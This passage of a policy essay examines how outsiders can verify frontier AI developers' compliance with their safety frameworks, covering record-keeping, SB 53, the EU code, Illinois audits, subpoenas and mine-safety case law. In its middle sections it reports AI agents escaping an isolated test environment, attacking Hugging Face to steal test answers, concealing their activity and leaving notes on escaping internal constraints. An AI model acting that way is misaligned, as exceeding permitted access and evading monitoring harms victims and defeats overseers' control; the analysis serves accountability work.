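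Developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, so they can easily test a version that no customer ever uses. The matching hashes show that Larkfield tested the same model file it released. They don't cover the filters, so Larkfield lists the change to the filters separately. Larkfield should also keep the model file so that a reviewer can rerun the test years later, as well as read the log.

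Reviewers need data on human performance to check some thresholds. In the August 2025 version of METR's template, a model reaches a cyber threshold if it solves, with a 50% success rate, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. To check a developer's finding about that threshold, a reviewer would need to know how many experts attempted each challenge and how long they took.

If a framework requires tests during development, reviewers need records from that period as well as a record of the release decision. METR's later version calls for lighter tests at several points, including each doubling of "effective compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and before the model gets new tools. A reviewer can find a missed test only by comparing the test log with a log of these triggers. For example, if effective compute grew sixteenfold (four doublings)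 after the first test, there should be at least four more tests. A reviewer who found only three would need the computing records to recognize the breach.

### Reasons written before the outcome

When Larkfield's head of safety writes down her reasons on 29 September, she doesn't know whether anything will go wrong or which clause a critic will rely on. By the time someone complains, Larkfield's lawyers know both and can choose the reason that fits best. Even an honest explanation given later may be wrong, because people tend to fill gaps in memory with what they would normally have done. Google may have decided before 12 February that its existing evaluations covered Deep Think, but a spokesperson's answer to a critic can't show this the way a dated note would.

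A reviewer can also test reasons that were written down at the time. The reason in Larkfield's record is that no serious flaws were open, so if the experts' own notes show one, that reason is wrong.

The EU's code requires signatories to give the AI Office a detailed justification for releasing a model. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but must still supply the justification without delay. The code is less strict about contemporaneous records of "key decisions" on risk. Signatories must keep track of these decisions, but they may leave the information scattered and compile it when the AI Office asks. By then, whoever compiles it knows what the AI Office is looking for and could leave out unfavorable records.

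Records made at the time can be dishonest too. Staff who expect a review may write what they want reviewers to read, so automatic logs from a test are usually better evidence than a memo about it. Larkfield could also publish a hash of the whole decision record on release day. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but if Larkfield later disclosed the record, anyone could check that it hadn't been changed since. The hash wouldn't show whether the record was originally true.

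### Who gets to see what

A record like this would mostly stay inside the company. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The EU's code requires developers to send the AI Office a longer Model Report, with no redactions except those required by national security law.

| Entry in the record | Public report under SB 53 | Model Report under the EU's code |
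|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release date and intended uses, but no version identifier | Each version on the market or in use, and how they differ |
| Test settings and elicitation | Summary of the assessments | How the developer ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities |
| Raw results | Summary of the results | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation |
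| Safeguards tested | Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Every safeguard, how it meets the code, and its limits |
| Reasons | Not listed | Detailed justification, and what would undermine it |
| Who decided | Not listed | How the developer decided, and whether outsiders influenced it |
| Dissent | Not listed | Not listed |
| Departures from the framework | Not listed | Not listed |

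Neither text expressly requires the last two entries, which are probably the most useful to someone looking for a breach. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, so a developer may have to mention a departure anyway. But a report could leave out an expert's objection and still be accurate.

System cards sometimes contain more than SB 53 requires. For example, OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that it had run only 34 of 40 challenges in one test, a detail that a summary could easily have left out. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the overall danger from its models, so they are useful background but a poor substitute for a record of one release.

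The five random samples in the Model Report let the AI Office look at some of the model's behaviour directly, but they can miss problems. If a model cheated in 10 of 200 attempts, five random transcripts would include at least one of those ten only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and the signatory must add any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. But the signatory decides which transcripts meet that standard, and the AI Office may have no reason to ask for more.

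The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for the public to check. Before passing SB 53, the California Legislature removed assessments of these models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Large developers instead send confidential summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Under New York's *A. 9449*, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than every three months, and must consider passing the summaries on to the Attorney General.

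### Keeping and redacting records

The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, had the strongest rule on test records among the American texts. It required developers to record their tests and results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure (AGORA's copy of the bill, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). New York dropped this duty when it rewrote the act to resemble SB 53.

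| Text | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The unredacted version of whatever it redacts from a published document | Five years |
| RAISE Act as amended | The same | Five years |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Its unredacted safety protocol, with the date of every revision, and replicable details of its tests and results | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years |
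| EU's code, evaluations | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and results, and its safeguards | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| EU's code, incidents | Information about serious incidents | At least five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |

SB 53 requires developers to keep what they redact for five years, but not what they leave out, which gives them an incentive to write vaguely. A developer that publishes "the model solved [redacted] of 40 tasks" has to keep the number. It doesn't have to if it instead writes "the model performed within expected limits", because it has redacted nothing. The Attorney General could perhaps argue that the vaguer sentence is not a proper summary of the results. But because the law requires only summaries, a developer can legitimately leave out most of the detail and, as far as SB 53 is concerned,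 delete it.

A developer can close this gap by promising in its statutory framework to keep test records, since SB 53 would then require it to do so. METR's template includes a commitment to keep detailed records throughout a model's life. New York's office might also be able to restore the old duty by regulation. The amended act lets it consider additional "reporting or publication requirements", but a duty to keep records privately is neither. The office would probably have to rely on its general power to implement the act.

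The EU's code has a smaller gap. Its ten-year rule arguably doesn't cover key decisions, because it comes after the list of technical descriptions but before the paragraph on those decisions. The *Overview of the Code of Practice*, an unofficial summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the rule more broadly, as covering detailed records of safety and risk management. The broader reading would be more useful to a reviewer, who under the narrower one could find test results from nine years ago but not the reasons for the release.

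Both state laws let a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The New York State Senate's text, like California's, requires the developer to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. A reader should then know that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is. But the developer makes the first judgement of what is necessary, and the reader can't check that judgement without seeing the redacted text.

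### When a developer reports its own lapse

In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI came close to admitting that it had breached its safety framework. Gallagher notes that the introduction describes OpenAI as "activating associated safeguards", while on page 29 the company acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would have been misled.

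Outsiders could check the admission by comparing two documents OpenAI had published. The framework listed the required safeguards, and the card gave the model's rating and described the weakness of its monitoring. They couldn't check OpenAI's excuse this way because it depended on proxy tests for autonomy and the opinions of internal experts.

xAI's dishonesty score for Grok Code Fast 1 was checkable for the same reason. Neither company called what it had done a breach, but both disclosed the facts and disputed what followed from them, which is still much more useful to a reviewer than a general assurance of compliance.

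A full admission would identify the broken promise and point to evidence. Larkfield might publish this:

> Section 4 of version 2.1 requires all 40 tasks in every run. Our fourth run on build 212 covered only 38, because two tasks crashed. We found this on 6 November and reran all 40 on the same model file on 9 November. The model solved 19. We had already treated the model as cyber-capable, so our decision would have been the same. Both logs are in the archive.

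A reviewer with access to the archive could confirm almost every sentence. They could also have found the lapse without Larkfield's help, because five full runs should produce 200 transcripts and the archive would contain only 198.

Developers have little legal reason to publish notices admitting their own lapses. New York's act bases the fine on the severity of the violation and does not reduce it for developers that admit one. An Attorney General might be lenient with a company that promptly reported a small lapse, but the company can't count on it. Admissions are also a poor measure of compliance, since a developer that never checks its own records will find no lapses to admit.

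### Secrets, security and candour

Commercial secrecy has blocked reviews before. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how software calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected as intellectual property. They recommend arrangements that let an organisation audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. For Larkfield, this would mean a contract that lets it keep the outside experts' notes and show them to a regulator.

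Much of Larkfield's record, such as the head of safety's sign-off on 29 September, would be of little use to a competitor. The prompts and tools that got the most out of the model might be more valuable. That is a good reason not to publish them, but it doesn't excuse Larkfield from keeping them. SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act already allow redactions for trade secrets.

Security is a more serious objection, because it applies to keeping records as well as publishing them. An attacker could learn from transcripts of a model breaking into computers, and would have reason to steal an archive that also listed unfixed flaws. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encryption, access controls and a log of who opens which records. Larkfield could also store the dangerous transcripts separately and put only their scores and hashes in the main record. This would reduce the risk but not remove it,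 and the EU's code requires a developer to protect its descriptions of evaluations for at least ten years.

The hardest objection to answer is that candid records become evidence against the people who write them. When prosecutors tried Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, over the safety of its pipelines, they used the company's own documents against it. An engineer who knows this may raise a concern by phone, or not at all. The record would then contain fewer doubts, and the developer might make worse decisions as a result.

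It is unclear how strong this effect would be at AI companies. But developers also have a reason to want good records. For an executive relying on SB 53's good-faith exception for statements about compliance, a signed test log from the day before the statement would be about the best evidence available. The same log doesn't protect against a charge of breaching the framework, and may prove the breach. A developer that expects to keep its promises therefore gains more from good records than one that expects to break them.

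Keeping written dissent confidential may help a little. California and New York already exempt the summaries on internal use from their public records laws, and they could do the same for written dissent, though an Attorney General could presumably still use it. Requiring everyone who reviews a release to mark "agree" or "disagree" and sign might help more. If Larkfield only invites comments, a worried employee can stay silent without anyone noticing, but with a required signature the employee would have to either record the objection or sign a false statement.

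## How outsiders obtain and check the evidence

Most of a record like Larkfield's stays inside the company. Outsiders have six main ways to obtain such evidence: the developer's published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers, a regulator's power to demand information, subpoenas, and independent audits. Those later in the list generally give deeper access. Investigators have already used several of them to examine OpenAI, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

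### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, without the filters that limit high-risk hacking in the public versions. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

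The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Some of the best evidence came from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. In a letter to OpenAI on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts cited a technical report in which Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 hostile actions. OpenAI had no control over that report. But Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack, so its records can't show what OpenAI's monitoring detected or who was supposed to be watching.

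### Published documents

Watchdogs can find a breach by comparing a framework with a system card, as they did with xAI's limit on dishonesty. Anyone can do this at almost no cost, but the developer chooses what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes a test's precise conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

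OpenAI's public incident log may be an example of evidence that outsiders can check. California states in its complaint against OpenAI that the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) reports that the log lists only 28 incidents.

The higher number is better sourced. It appears in the complaint, and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". Both statements come from his office, though, and neither defines a loss of control. The figure of 28 seems to have only one source, a small local outlet. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI left more than 50 incidents out of its log. It might have had a sensible rule for what to include, such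 as a minimum severity, but someone who read only the log would not have known that there were more.

### Incident reports

The state laws on frontier AI also require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the government without being asked. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The limit is 24 hours in all three states if the risk is imminent.

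The reports contain little detail. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests, but from 2029 it will publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals.

The developer makes the first judgement of whether an event qualifies, and the definition is narrow. An incident counts if:

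- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

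California's definition, which was in force in July, is nearly the same. Nobody has reported any injuries from the Hugging Face attack, and a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI therefore probably had to report the attack to California only if the deception clause applied. It arguably did, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, and Focal News reports that the agents tried to conceal their activity. But OpenAI could respond that the concealment did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

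Many of the other incidents may also have fallen outside the definition, so the gap between 80 and 28, if real, is not evidence that OpenAI broke the reporting rules. The EU's code of practice covers more, since signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

A broader definition would not have helped while the attack was under way, because OpenAI did not know about it. Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer with poor monitoring can fail to notice an incident, never report it, and still comply. The Illinois act partly addresses this by also letting members of the public report incidents, so a victim like Hugging Face could alert the state directly.

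### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that nobody wrote down, and they can tell an investigator which documents to ask for. Their help in identifying documents seems to have mattered after the Hugging Face attack. The attorneys general quoted press reports that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests. One of those reports was based on accounts from four people familiar with OpenAI's model training. In another case, an agent had reportedly left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

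The letter asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, including anything about such notes and any concern or recommendation about extra safeguards for testing. Investigators who had read only OpenAI's public statements might not have known to ask for either.

The Illinois act will bar developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee can report to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Journalists are not on that list, so the act probably won't protect someone who speaks to a reporter. The term also leaves out outside experts hired to attack the company's models, because they are not employees. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California's SB 53 protects a similar group.

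To qualify, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A developer that breaks a promise in a statutory framework violates the act, so the employee can report it without showing any danger. If the framework is voluntary, the employee would usually have to show such a danger.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the whistleblower has accused. Anonymity may offer little protection if only four people at the company knew about the problem. The act also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, but it cites the wrong section, apparently by mistake. Legislators should correct the citation because the error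 might worry potential whistleblowers.

A whistleblower's account is often partial or second-hand. The former Larkfield employee who said the experts had finished half of their programme may have left before the experts did the other half, so a reviewer would still need the invoices or the test log.

### The EU AI Office's powers

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act requires it to keep. The Commission can also demand any further information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

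If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, can be fined up to the same maximum as one that fails to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the Act as adopted, these powers and the fines became available in August 2026.

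The AI Office could have used these powers to settle the question about Google's Deep Think by asking which model ran on 12 February and when Google finished each evaluation. Google would have faced a fine for a misleading answer. A spokesperson who gives a watchdog group a misleading answer by email risks much less. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to test a model.

But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, because a company can answer a narrow question accurately without mentioning the main problem. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so it is less clear what the AI Office could demand about it. Because the Commission must protect trade secrets, the public might learn only that it had closed a case.

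### California's subpoena

US state investigators have mostly used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced one on 24 August. California served one at the end of September as part of a formal investigation it had announced in August, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

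A subpoena can reach almost anything in a company's files, including drafts, chat messages and objections that were left out of a report. The investigator chooses what to ask for, but the company searches its own files and initially decides what to withhold. An investigator who thinks it has withheld too much has to go to court.

Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance on 16 November, about seven weeks after serving the subpoena. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had so far supplied "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which described selected incidents at a high level. He also alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

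OpenAI disputes this account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information and would continue to do so. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. His quoted remarks don't specifically address the redactions or the missing details.

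No court appears to have ruled on any of this yet. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, since the communications could identify victims or describe unfixed flaws. Seven weeks is also not long for a large search of company files. The alleged refusal to describe all the incidents is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had evidently counted them.

If California is right that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, the investigation at least partly succeeded, because the state learned something that was not in the public log. But the count does not show whether the incidents had a common cause, or whether the same promised safeguard was missing each time.

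Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which the site labels as AI-assisted, reports that the state alleges OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. To check this allegation, a reviewer would want details that blog posts are unlikely to contain: the alerts from July, a list of the test runs that the monitoring covered, and the names of the staff on duty.

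The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. In discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, the state's lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a judge can order the company to produce documents and penalise it for refusing. The judge can also restrict who sees sensitive documents. But discovery is slow, and if the two sides settle, the public may never see most of the evidence.

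SB 53 lets a developer delete much of the detail behind its reports, and even a court order can't recover deleted files. A letter warning a company to preserve its records can protect only those it still has, so it was useful that the 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its announcement. They warned that failing to preserve the records could lead to court sanctions if litigation followed.

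### Third-party compliance reviews

Investigators usually send subpoenas after something has gone wrong. An independent reviewer can also look at ordinary decisions that nobody has complained about. In what Homewood and colleagues call a third-party compliance review, an outside body assesses whether a company is following its safety framework.

"Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" divides the design of a review into six questions: who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings affect its decisions, and when the review happens. For each question, the paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could begin with a modest review and expand it later.

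How much a reviewer can find out depends heavily on the information they are given. Suppose Larkfield commissions a review of its release on 30 September. A reviewer who sees only internal reports would read that outside experts spent 206 hours attacking the safeguards and that Larkfield fixed three serious flaws. A reviewer who can also interview people could ask the expert who rated a fourth flaw as serious to explain why. With technical access, the reviewer could check whether that flaw can still be exploited in the released model.

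Timing also matters because Larkfield can fix the fourth flaw before anyone uses the model if the reviewer raises it on 25 September. In November, the reviewer can only record that Larkfield may have broken its clause. But an early review can't check promises that apply only after release, such as monitoring.

Few organisations are obviously qualified to do this work. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the necessary independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could subcontract or form consortia. An accounting firm could check the signatures and dates, for example, while a specialist reran the tests.

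Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. Compliance can improve even if the reviewer finds nothing, because staff who know that someone will check the test log are more likely to finish the tests. Homewood and colleagues also say that reviews create information security risks, cost money, and can damage the company's reputation, but they think practices from other industries can partly reduce these problems.

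The security risk is the most serious of the three, because every reviewer with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. If a review finds that a company has broken its promises, the reputational damage harms only the company, and the public benefits from finding out. But the risk of that damage gives a company that orders its own review a reason to keep the scope narrow.

### How much an audit can prove

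Audits can differ greatly in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require the auditor to have more access to things such as model internals, training processes, how computing power is allocated, governance records and staff. The last column of the table is an invented illustration.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Is it feasible now? | What it might involve at Larkfield |
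|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, it is the peak of current practice | Rerunning the cyber test and reading the log that Larkfield supplies |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and assess risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers | Interviewing the head of safety and the experts, and reading the dissent |
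| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet | Searching the training and computing records for missed tests |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet | Establishing that Larkfield has not forged its log or hidden a model |

At the levels feasible today, an audit is much better at catching careless breaches than deliberate ones. Larkfield's auditor might notice that a test log covers 38 tasks instead of 40, but if Larkfield had invented the two missing results, the auditor might well miss it. A clean report at AAL-1 or AAL-2 is therefore weak evidence that a company willing to lie has complied.

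Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may have an interest in more auditing. But they also concede that the two highest levels don't exist yet, which does little to promote auditing.

They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them no longer holds. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a yearly audit would have to cover several models and specify which model each finding applied to.

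### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require these audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require developers to have a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

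From then on, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks. That section includes the duty to follow the framework, so the auditor must check whether the company did what it promised. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. But the act requires the auditor to assess only compliance, not whether the framework is adequate.

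The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Auditor | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |
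| Developer | The full report, which it must keep for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
| Attorney General and the state's emergency agency | A redacted copy of the report |
| Public | A high-level summary and a redacted copy, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |

The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, list the auditor's staff and any conflicts of interest, and describe the audit method and the information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

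Even the Attorney General gets only a redacted copy by default. The act exempts unredacted versions from public-records requests, which suggests that the state might sometimes obtain the full report. But the Attorney General would probably need a subpoena to get it, and could then end up in the same kind of dispute that California is having with OpenAI.

The act also lets developers restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on their premises. These restrictions are a reasonable precaution against theft, but they make the audit harder to review. If someone asks three years later how the auditor reached a conclusion, the auditor may have no records to consult. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping a list of every file it showed the auditor, with a hash of each.

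The auditor has to judge whether the developer "substantially complied". If Larkfield ran only 38 of its 40 tasks in one of five runs, the auditor could reasonably treat that as minor and leave it out of the report. A clean audit therefore does not prove that the developer kept every promise, and the penalty clause makes no exception for minor lapses.

The compulsory audit does not cover incident reporting, because that is in a different section of the act. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor can check whether the developer kept any promises it made there. But the auditor has no duty to check whether the developer reported its incidents to the state. California is now trying to get roughly this kind of information from OpenAI.

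SB 315 passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to the law firm Akerman. Trade groups opposed it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association complained that the state had no standards or qualified evaluators for such audits, and urged the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. Another group warned of "untested auditors".

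Akerman and Latham & Watkins both consider this concern substantial, and Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for auditors now. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no broadly recognised standards for AI safety audits exist. This gap is less of a problem for auditing compliance than it would be for auditing adequacy, because the auditor can check the developer's conduct against the framework. But an auditor would still need an industry standard to judge whether a developer had kept a vague promise, such as Larkfield's original one to take "appropriate action where necessary".

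### Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays

An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois rules bar a developer from paying more for a clean report, but they allow it to replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one without any official's approval.

The small market probably makes this worse. Akerman estimates that the act covers perhaps a dozen companies. If an auditor had three of them as clients, all paying equal fees, it would lose a third of its income from this work if it upset one and lost its business. A large accounting firm could absorb the loss, but it might hope to sell the same company other services, and the act does not specify whether the prospect of those sales counts as a financial interest.

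There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this kind of conflict matters. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

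The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that payment alone was the problem. If anything, the result is more worrying for AI audits than for pollution audits. The Gujarat auditors misreported pollution readings that somebody else could have retaken, and it is much easier to distort a judgement about whether an AI company's deviation was "material" without getting caught.

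An audit by a dependent auditor still has some value, because the auditor signs a public report that describes the method, and a regulator might later open the same archive. If the auditor stated that Larkfield kept all 200 transcripts and the archive contained 198, the false statement would embarrass the auditor. Such an auditor's factual findings therefore deserve more trust than the overall verdict.

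Brundage and colleagues accept that the objection is serious. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

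Illinois could adopt a version of the Gujarat scheme without building much, because its emergency agency will already be collecting fees from large developers to cover the cost of administering the act. Legislators could let the agency choose each auditor from a shortlist and pay it from those fees. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

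## How courts have judged companies against their own safety plans

An audit can find that a developer broke its framework, but only a court can impose the fine. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI developer followed its safety framework. American courts have decided similar disputes about coal mines and pipelines since the 1970s, because the law also requires their operators to write safety plans and follow them.

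### Whether self-written plans reduce risk

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation entangles government and industry far more than other regulation does. Regulators have to intervene at several stages, and it is often unclear what counts as "good management". A judge deciding whether a company followed its plan faces the same uncertainty.

Coglianese and Crum apply the idea to AI. They want companies to repeatedly plan, act, check the results and correct the plan. They would demand more of companies whose earlier tools had caused problems, which might include more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of the plan.

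Some evidence suggests that the approach works. In the 1990s, fourteen American states began requiring manufacturers to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants and found that those under such laws cut their toxic releases by more than the rest and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the government required food companies to plan for safety, though they warn that good results are never guaranteed.

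Bennear's figures come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory, so part of the improvement could come from changes in how plants reported. To test this, she checked whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals. The states that chose to pass these laws may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Nobody could do the same study for SB 53, because the catastrophes it is meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, whereas a plant releases a measurable weight of chemicals every year. Researchers could at most measure whether developers finish more of the tests they promise.

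### Three untreated doors

In January 1974, a federal inspector found three doors in the Zeigler No. 9 coal mine in Kentucky that the company, Zeigler, had not treated with fire retardant. The mine's ventilation plan required the treatment for wood in doors and other ventilation controls. Zeigler had added that requirement two months earlier, apparently at the government's suggestion. Each door needed about four hours' work. The inspector gave the company six days to treat them, then extended the deadline twice. When Zeigler missed the last deadline, on 1 February, he ordered the miners out. The mine reopened four hours later with the doors treated.

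Neither side disputed these facts. Zeigler argued that it had broken only its plan, and that doing so was not against the law. Inspectors could issue this kind of order only for a violation of a "mandatory health or safety standard". The 1969 mine safety act defined these as standards that Congress had written into the act or that the government added later, after consulting industry, labour and the states. Zeigler's plan was in neither group.

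Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Zeigler Coal Co. v. Kleppe* (1976), Judge Wilkey admitted that a literal reading of the mine safety act favoured the company. He rejected that reading because it would also have made many of the government's mining regulations unenforceable. He thought Congress, which had passed the act after a mine disaster in 1968, could hardly have intended that result. He also noted that methane explosions had recently killed 26 people at another Kentucky mine.

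The government had argued that a plan operators didn't have to follow was no better than no plan. Wilkey disagreed, since thinking through a mine's ventilation problems might lead an operator to make the mine safer even if the plan wasn't binding. Bennear's results are consistent with his reasoning. But Wilkey concluded that Congress had wanted more than planning, and that operators had to follow their plans.

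Zeigler's better argument was that inspectors could now avoid the consultation process by insisting that each mine put a new rule in its plan. Wilkey answered that an operator could refuse a term and defend the refusal at a hearing. He also said the government could demand only terms that concerned ventilation, methane or dust and dealt with the particular conditions of that mine. In a 1985 case before the federal mine safety commission, FMSHRC, an operator was still relying on the requirement about particular conditions to attack a term in its plan. But an operator that had "freely put his name" to a plan was bound by it, except perhaps where a term went outrageously beyond the government's powers.

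California's SB 53 penalises an AI developer for breaking its own framework, so Zeigler's main question, whether a company's own safety plan can be enforced against it, is already settled for frameworks the law requires. Zeigler is still relevant to voluntary frameworks. Wilkey treated the plan as enforceable partly because a mandatory standard explicitly required operators to adopt one. No law requires Anthropic to have a Responsible Scaling Policy in addition to its statutory framework, so the same reasoning would not make that policy binding.

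An AI developer would also find it harder than Zeigler to complain about the terms of its statutory framework, because in California the developer chooses every commitment itself. In Zeigler's case, officials suggested the rule about the doors, and the mine could not operate normally without an approved plan.

### The British duty to follow a safety case

British law explicitly requires offshore oil and gas operators to follow their own safety plans. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government made operators write a safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards on an installation and shows how the operator controls them. Under the current rules, the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, an installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must then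 follow the procedures in the safety case that may affect health or safety, and failing to do so is a criminal offence.

The regulations also give the operator a defence in emergencies if it proves that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety, and that there was no time to revise the safety case.

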